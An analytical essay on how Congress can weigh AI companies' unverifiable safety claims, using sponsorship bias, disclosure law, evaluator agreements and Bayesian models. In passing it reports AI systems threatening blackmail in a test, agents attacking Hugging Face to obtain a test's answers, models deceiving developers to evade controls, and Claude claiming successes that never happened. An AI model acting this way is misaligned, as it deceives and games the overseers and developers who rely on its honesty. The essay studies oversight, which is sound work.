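Medicine has much better evidence on how sponsorship affects research. Lundh and colleagues' Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), combined 75 papers comparing drug and device studies with and without industry sponsors. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independent studies had favourable results and half had favourable conclusions, the figures for sponsored studies would be about 64% and 67%.

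The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks could not explain the difference. For example, a manufacturer can run a flawless trial that compares its drug with a low dose of a competitor's. Altman's claim that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer forbidden requests raises a similar problem, because OpenAI chose its own older model as the comparison.

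Sponsored studies were also less likely to have conclusions that agreed with their results (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). This matters for congressional testimony because members usually hear only the conclusion.

The comparison with AI has limits. Drug manufacturers nearly always want a favourable result, whereas an AI company might want a favourable or an unfavourable one. Most of the AI findings that reach Congress are also about harm, and the Cochrane review was inconclusive on harms. Its ratio of 1.37 came from only four papers, with a confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93.

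Nobody can calculate such ratios for AI yet, because that would take many independent tests of the same models, and outsiders can't test an unreleased model without permission. Drug companies have to register most trials publicly and submit detailed data to the Food and Drug Administration before they can sell a new drug. AI companies face no such federal requirement, so self-interest could affect their tests more than it does in medicine. It could also affect them less, since some of their researchers joined because they were worried about AI.

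### Facebook's research on teenagers

Congress has previously relied on a technology company's account of its own research. At a House hearing on 25 March 2021, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, about children's mental health. He said the research he had seen showed that using social apps to connect with other people can have mental health benefits.

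Facebook also had less favorable research. That September the *Wall Street Journal* published findings from internal documents about Instagram, which Facebook owns. On a 2019 slide, Facebook's researchers wrote that the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

Zuckerberg's answer was probably true, because his researchers had also found benefits and he claimed very little by saying "can". A member of Congress who wanted to know about the harms would have had to ask what else the research showed, and then obtain the research.

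Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked Facebook for its internal research in August 2021, a month before The Wall Street Journal reported on it. Facebook sent them six pages that included none of its studies. It said it kept internal research confidential to encourage frank discussion among its staff.

After the story came out, Facebook argued that the one in three were girls who already had body image issues, and that some of the research relied on only 40 teenagers. It also said that for 11 of the 12 problems it had asked about, teenage girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. These were fair points, and Facebook could have made them in March if Zuckerberg had described the research in full. Instead, Congress got the documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee, who testified that October.

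The closest AI parallel to the Facebook case is perhaps OpenAI's reply to House Democrats in August 2026, which did not mention that two employees had reportedly warned executives before the Hugging Face breach. In other ways the precedent fits badly. Anthropic volunteered its blackmail result, while Facebook's research became public through a leak. Congress also has far fewer outside sources on a model that only the developer can run than it had on Instagram, because academics could survey teenagers without Facebook's permission.

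The Facebook case also gives companies an incentive to do less of the research that could embarrass them, though an executive who watched the Haugen hearings might instead decide to be more open. Congress should therefore be careful not to punish a company merely for looking for problems.

### What witnesses must declare

Witnesses from outside government must disclose some financial interests before testifying to a House committee, but the requirement covers little. Logan Graham completed the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* for the December 2025 hearing on the espionage campaign. He had to list federal grants, federal contracts and foreign government payments that he or Anthropic had received in the previous 36 months and that related to the hearing's subject. He also had to say whether he was a fiduciary, such as a director, officer or adviser, of any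 organisation with an interest in that subject.

Graham reported no payments of either kind and answered "N/A" to the question about fiduciary roles. He added that Anthropic had unpaid agreements with the US and British government institutes that test its models.

The form has no question about equity. A witness could own millions of dollars' worth of shares in their employer and leave every box empty. A director such as Amodei would have to list Anthropic as an organisation he serves, but wouldn't have to disclose the size of his stake. The public therefore can't tell from the form whether Graham owned any shares.

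Witnesses also decide which payments relate to the hearing. In July 2025 Anthropic had announced an agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Graham evidently didn't think the agreement related to a hearing on cyber threats. That reading is defensible, but members might have preferred to make the judgement themselves.

The House rule does not apply to the Senate. Altman told senators in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but only because Senator John Kennedy asked him about money.

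Adding a question about equity to the form would be easy, but it would achieve little for company executives, because members already know that Anthropic's head of red-teaming wants Anthropic to do well. The question would be more useful for professors and nonprofit staff, whose interests are less obvious. Anthropic itself says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

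### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its August report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was low as of July 2026. METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They had much less confidence in its safeguards and alignment training.

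They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This makes the reassurance fragile. If models are safe mainly because they lack certain abilities, a company has to establish safety again each time it builds a more capable one.

The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had removed from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The private material did not change METR's overall conclusion, but it did change one of the main reasons for believing it. A congressional aide who read only the public version would have come away too confident in the monitoring. (The report also includes a review of the misalignment assessment by Claude,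 which is self-grading in the most literal sense.)

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its checks. They called the review relatively lightweight because they worked only from the report and did not examine the systems it describes.

METR had much more access for its work on the pace of research. Between 12 August and 29 October, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold,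 although Anthropic had told the public that it had not reached that threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

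That is a serious reason, and it would also concern people worried about the speed of AI development. It is also convenient, because outsiders would need the redacted evidence to dispute either organisation's estimate. METR at least published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't do this job. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. He also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

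Gyges is right about authority. The reviews are some evidence of METR's independence, since METR publicly criticised Anthropic's survey, its monitoring and its account of the threshold. But they don't show how METR would behave if it concluded that Anthropic had to stop work on a profitable model.

Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, points out that auditors need settled methods, and there aren't any for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She would therefore rather companies published the evidence, so that many researchers could argue about what it means. Even an evaluator with excellent access could be wrong, and others are unlikely to notice if only the evaluator has seen the data.

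### The autumn 2026 agreements with evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Altman then promised "employee level" access. Both companies also joined a White House accord whose members pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The agreements that followed are more generous than OpenAI's published contract terms from a year earlier, but they differ considerably from each other.

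| | OpenAI's usual terms, November 2025 | Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Models meant for release, with more if a test requires it | A handful of models, their written reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have |
| Payment | Offered to every evaluator, though some decline | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | None for METR's autumn assessment, but free use of Anthropic's models |
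| Redaction | Evaluators can't disclose confidential information without permission | OpenAI can ask for the removal of any non-public information | Anthropic can remove material in categories set beforehand, and decides what belongs in them |
| Publication | OpenAI must approve it in writing | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results on internal-only models | Anthropic can't veto METR's findings |

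Anthropic's side of the table draws partly on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The redaction terms for this access look narrower than those for METR's November assessment, which let Anthropic remove anything non-public. But Anthropic decides what falls into each redaction category, so the improvement depends on how it applies the categories.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; METR; Apollo Research; and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more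 access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying term. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. If Transluce found that a similar model was deceiving its developers, it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gets the complete report. But it could not publish the result, so Congress would not learn of it from Transluce's public report.

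Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. So if an employee told Apollo that executives had rushed a test, Apollo might be unable to report it. Apollo could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited its conclusions.

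Goodfire, by contrast, works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its findings may be very useful for making models safer, but a senator shouldn't treat them as an independent audit.

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR can set its own priorities within that run. METR's investigators had no mandate to study training after the Hugging Face breach, so this task fills an important gap.

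NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short, but he was pleased that OpenAI let credible evaluators do valuable work without being forced to. Both judgements seem right. OpenAI and Transluce plan to broaden access after the pilot, in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether Altman meant what he said.

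What a company wants and what Congress needs also differ in timing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding that a company has misdescribed its own tests, particularly if an executive is about to testify about them.

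Neither company's arrangement gives Congress any right to the evidence, but committees can invite the evaluators. On 15 September the House Science Committee held a briefing with representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face on AI systems escaping control. EconoTimes also reported that Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. Public funding would make evaluators less financially dependent on the companies, but they would still need the companies' permission for access.

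### What the law requires

Legislation could make disclosure and access compulsory. By early December 2026, only California had done much of this.

| Measure | What it requires of developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The largest publish a safety framework, and a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. | In force since 1 January 2026 |
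| New York's RAISE Act | The largest publish a safety framework and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing. Companies can volunteer their most advanced models for federal review before release. | In effect, with many details unsettled |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | They would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying an advanced model, and hand over information on request. | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025, not passed |

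Under SB 53, a company must say how much outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it doesn't have to use any. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions where it safely can and keep the unredacted information for five years. If a senator questioned a claim in 2028, the evidence behind a 2026 document might therefore still exist.

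SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's requirements and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic.

California's definition of an incident is narrow and mostly involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The thousands of posts that OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki might well not count as incidents. California officials can pass incident reports to the federal government, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

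New York's reporting deadline is shorter, and the act sets up an office to oversee developers. But like California, New York relies mainly on companies to describe their own risks. Both states can punish a company that fails to publish a summary, but neither routinely collects the transcripts it is based on.

Executive Order 14409 could give federal agencies much better evidence than either state gets, because federal experts can test a model themselves. But a company can decline to take part. In August 2026, Senator Mark Warner and four colleagues were still asking the administration whether independent experts could join the testing, and on what legal authority.

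The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, sponsored by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, goes furthest. The Energy Department could demand a model's code, training data and weights, and a developer that deployed a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would run its own tests, some classified, and report to Congress on how to regulate advanced AI. This would largely end Congress's dependence on companies' descriptions of their own tests, but it would also put some of the industry's most valuable secrets in one department. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

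## How much weight an unpublished finding can bear

Until a law gives Congress the right to see companies' evidence, members will have to decide how much to believe findings they can't check. They would lose real information by ignoring all of these findings, but accepting them all would let the companies decide what Congress believes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can help them find a sensible position in between.

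### An alarm and an all-clear

Every number in this example is invented. A member thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's new model is seriously dangerous. The company has a test that correctly flags 80% of seriously dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

Among 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous. The test would raise an alarm for 160 of the dangerous models and 80 of the 800 safe ones. If the company reports its results honestly, 160 of its 240 alarms are correct, so an alarm should raise the member's estimate from 20% to about 67%.

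The likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. It is how many times more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 80% divided by 10%, or 8. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by this ratio. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by 8 gives 2 to 1, or 67%.

Suppose the company also presents half of its negative results as alarming, because frightened members of Congress would be more likely to pass a law it wants. That adds 380 alarms, only 20 of them about dangerous models. A company that wants to reassure its customers might instead report half of its alarms as all-clears.

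| What the member hears | Reports of this kind | Dangerous models among them | Chance of danger | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest alarm | 240 | 160 | 67% | 8 |
| An alarm from a company that presents half its negative results as alarming | 620 | 180 | 29% | 1.6 |
| An honest all-clear | 760 | 40 | 5% | 0.22 |
| An all-clear from a company that suppresses half its alarms | 880 | 120 | 14% | 0.63 |

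Even the dishonest reports carry some information, since they move a member's estimate from 20% up to 29% or down to 14%. But the underlying data would be much more informative. If a member could check the result behind one of the 620 alarms, the estimate would move to 67% if the result was really positive and to 5% if it was negative.

A member usually doesn't know whether a company exaggerates. If the member thinks the company is equally likely to be honest or to exaggerate in this way, an alarm should raise the member's estimate of the probability of danger to about 40%. It should also raise the estimated probability that the company exaggerates from 50% to 72%, because companies that exaggerate sound more alarms.

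The test's quality matters as much as the company's honesty. Hong and colleagues calculated that their laboratory trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of novices' odds of success. If such a trial also gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect, someone who thought the doubling was 50% likely should still think it about 40% likely after the trial finds nothing. Amodei gave the Senate neither the detection rate nor the false-positive rate for his biology study, so a senator would have had to guess both.

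### Claims that nobody can verify

The invented company exaggerates at a fixed rate, but a real one can tailor its words to its audience, and the audience can allow for that. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an informed party with its own interests can convey when nobody can verify its claims. They found that the party can credibly say only which of several broad ranges the truth falls into, and that it can convey more when its interests are closer to the audience's.

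*Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Wolitzky 2024), gives a version of the model that is easy to apply. Suppose danger runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and the company wants Congress to act as if the danger were 10 points higher than it is. If Congress believed exact figures, the company would report a danger of 40 as 50. Congress would learn to subtract 10, the company would add more, and exact figures would soon mean nothing.

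The company can still credibly say "low" for anything below 30 and "high" for anything above. Congress then treats "low" as 15 and "high" as 65, the middle of each range. A company that finds a danger of 30 wants Congress to act as if it were 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no preference between the two words. Companies with lower results prefer "low" and those with higher results prefer "high", so none of them gains by lying.

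If the company wanted to add only 5 points, it could use three categories. If it wanted to add 25 or more, it would always give the more alarming answer, so Congress should ignore it. When a company wants to cause alarm, the top category is also the widest, so its most alarming answer is the least informative. Amodei's "substantial risk" could likewise cover anything from a modest danger to a near-certainty, although he said he left out the study's details for security reasons.

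In the model, lying carries no penalty. Real executives risk prosecution for knowingly false statements and would lose credibility if caught, so Congress can probably learn somewhat more from them than the model implies. But the law does little about emphasis or vague wording.

A company that always wants more alarm can still be believable about which danger is worse. In Wolitzky's example, a seller with two products wants to make a sale but doesn't care which one the buyer chooses, so the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. Hearing the answer raises the buyer's chance of buying from 1/2 to 2/3. Amodei told the Senate that he was worried about cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry "and especially biology". That ranking deserves more trust than his estimate of the overall danger, unless Anthropic stood to gain from concern about biology in particular.

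Congress can also ask a second witness who knows the same facts. In one of Wolitzky's models, two interested parties both tell the truth because the listener compares their answers and responds to any disagreement in a way that hurts them both. He notes that this may not be realistic, since such a response may not exist. Comparing answers also works only if both witnesses have seen the evidence. Bengio and Russell never told the Senate that they had seen Anthropic's biology results, whereas METR's investigators had read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

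### When silence is bad news

The reasoning changes when a company could prove what it says. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981), a seller has a box that holds up to 100 apples, and the buyer can count them after the sale. If the seller says there are at least six, the buyer should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. So the seller does best to disclose the exact number, even if it is low.

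Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion and suggested it could apply to a regulated firm trying to persuade its regulator. He called the regulator's best response "extreme skepticism", which means assuming the firm withholds information only if it is very unfavourable. This holds if communication costs nothing and the regulator can tell that something is missing.

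Those conditions are demanding, and Dranove and Jin (2010) list several more in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, including that sellers know the quality of their own products and that buyers draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence. They note that restaurants have not usually disclosed their hygiene reports until regulators made them. Cigarette makers were all reluctant to disclose long-term harm, even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others, because the news would have hurt the whole industry. AI companies could have the same reason to keep quiet about a weakness that all their models share.

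Disclosure also has downsides for AI companies, and they can be severe for biology research. Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, explains a model by the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia in which publishing information reduces a firm's value. Investors then can't tell whether a silent firm has bad news or good news that isn't worth the cost of publishing.

In a simple example with invented numbers, companies' results are spread evenly from 0 to 100, where 100 is the result a company would most like Congress to see, and publishing loses a company the equivalent of 20 points. A company with a result of 40 does equally well by publishing or staying silent, because publishing leaves it with 20, which is also the average result of the silent companies, which are those below 40. Congress should therefore assume that a silent company's result is 20 on average, not 0. If publishing loses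 a company 50 points or more, every company stays silent, and Congress learns nothing from the silence.

In Verrecchia's basic model, the cost of publishing is the same whatever the result. But publishing evidence of dangerous capabilities usually does more harm when the result is more alarming, because the transcripts would be more useful to an attacker. Anthropic wanted senators to take the biological danger seriously, so it might have withheld its scores because they were unimpressive, but the security reason for withholding them would have been stronger if they were impressive. A senator could therefore conclude very little from the missing questions and transcripts.

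Security concerns don't explain why a witness would leave out harmless details, such as whether Anthropic had compared its model with a search engine. A senator might have assumed that Amodei didn't mention this comparison because it wouldn't have helped him, and that would have been roughly right. The day after the hearing, Anthropic listed the comparison among the experiments it still wanted to run. It also wrote that it had "developed quantitative evaluations" with the experts, but it published no scores from them. A committee therefore has to ask whether a number is missing because the company dislikes the result or because it never ran the test.

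Members also can't be suspicious of an omission they don't know about. When OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face breach in August 2026, few people outside the company could have guessed that its agents had also spent weeks posting on a German wiki.

### The cases compared

| Claim | Level at the time | Who could check | The company's interest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023: GPT-4 refuses forbidden requests more than 99% of the time | Test published in summary, figure little more than asserted | Only OpenAI, though outsiders could try their own prompts | To reassure customers and regulators | The revised system card still doesn't contain the figure |
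| Amodei, 2023: models can fill in some steps in misusing biology, but unreliably | Shown privately | Gryphon Scientific, and perhaps the officials Anthropic briefed | Alarm supported its case for testing rules but could bring limits on its own models | Gryphon gave partial support that December, without scores |
| Amodei, 2023: a substantial risk that models will fill in all the steps within two to three years | Asserted, with a general argument about computing power | Anyone, after the deadline | As above | Not true in mid-2025, unclear by July 2026 |
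| Clark, 2025: Claude threatened blackmail in a test | Close to published in full | Anyone willing to pay to use the models | Alarm supported its case for testing, but the result embarrassed its best model | Anthropic had already repeated the test on competitors' models |
| Graham, 2025: Chinese state hackers automated 80 to 90% of a campaign with Claude | Published in summary, some evidence shown privately | Victims, authorities and partners for the break-ins, only Anthropic for the percentage | Alarm supported chip controls, but the misuse was embarrassing | No public confirmation of the percentage |
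| Anthropic, 2026: Mythos can find and exploit serious software flaws | Shown privately | Federal agencies, selected companies and software maintainers | Alarm could attract government customers but also restrictions | Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found while testing it |
| OpenAI, 2026: its agents attacked Hugging Face to get a test's solutions | Published in summary | METR and Redwood, from records OpenAI supplied | To limit blame and legal liability | METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring |

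The Mythos and blackmail findings deserve the most confidence because people outside Anthropic could repair the flaws or rerun the scenario. Altman's 99% figure deserves the least, but a busy senator might easily have ranked it first because it was the most precise number of the group and came with a footnote.

### What made some claims more credible

A specific claim is more credible if someone could show it is wrong. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's boast of being "the best ulcer doctor in the world". Altman's "bar of safety" was closer to the doctor's boast. His 99% figure sounded as checkable as the diamond's weight, but only OpenAI could check it. Anyone can look up the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos found, because it has a number in a public catalogue.

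Putting a date on a forecast makes it possible to judge later. Amodei deserves credit for naming two to three years, since a vaguer warning could never have been proved wrong. But he didn't define success or give a probability, so people can still argue about whether he was right. In December 2025 Graham told the House that AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a data center" might be achievable around the end of 2026. Even with a date, that forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong, because something can be achievable without ever happening. A better forecast would state, for example, that there is a 40% chance that at least a quarter of novices with an unfiltered model will complete a named set of laboratory tasks by a given month.

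An admission against interest is more credible because the company had a reason not to make it. In the invented example, an alarm from the company that suppresses half of its alarms still means a 67% chance of danger, the same as if the company were honest. An all-clear from the company that exaggerates danger still means a 5% chance. Members can therefore discount a report that serves the company's interests and take a report against those interests nearly at face value.

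It is often hard to tell which findings serve an AI company's interests, though. Claude's blackmail embarrassed Anthropic, but it also supported the company's argument that governments should test AI models. Admissions are most convincing when they weaken the witness's own argument. Graham wanted the House to take AI-driven hacking seriously, yet he wrote that Claude had invented login details and claimed successes that never happened. Amodei called for mandatory testing but accepted in his written testimony that it could cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", which would presumably have affected his own company.

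Replication by outsiders can add more than any of these. If a second team runs an equally good, fully independent test and also gets an alarm, the chance of danger rises from 67% to 94%. Reviewing the company's own data can reveal a misreported result, as METR's reviews sometimes did, but it may not reveal that the test itself was bad.

Other people repeating a finding adds almost no evidence for it. The House Committee on Homeland Security took its account of the Chinese campaign from Anthropic's report, and Chhabra and Graham then described the same campaign at two hearings. A member who treated three such accounts as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, would go from 20% to 99% confidence in the finding based on a single investigation.

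### What a committee could ask for

A committee could learn much of what it needs for these judgements without seeing a dangerous prompt or transcript. It could ask a company for five things:

- The sample. How many questions, people and models did the test include, and how many tries did each model have? Staff could then work out whether the result might be luck.
- The baseline. How well did people do with only the internet, and how well did the previous model do? If nobody measured this, the company should say so.
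- The scoring. What counted as success, who judged it, and did the company set the rule before it saw the results?
- The failed tests. What other tests or versions of this test did the company run, and what did they show? If a company runs five independent tests like the one in the example and reports any alarm, the chance of danger is only about 38%, because a safe model has a 41% chance of setting off at least one.
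- Who saw the data. Which outsiders read the transcripts rather than a summary, who paid them, and could they publish a disagreement?

For biology, the committee should accept totals rather than scores by topic. Some experts may want to remain anonymous, and the company could then name their employer or describe their qualifications.

Members could easily request data through questions for the record, but they have to choose to use them that way. After the December 2025 hearing, Representative Walkinshaw used his one written question to Graham to ask for recommendations. Graham sent three, including tighter controls on exports of advanced chips.

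Dranove and Jin cite research showing that a duty to disclose can lead companies to gather less information when gathering it is expensive. They give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects. A committee that demands results should therefore also ask which important dangers the company has not tested for.

These five answers would give an attacker very little, so security is a poor excuse for withholding them. If a company has the answers but won't provide them, a committee can reasonably apply Milgrom's scepticism and assume that they would weaken the company's case.
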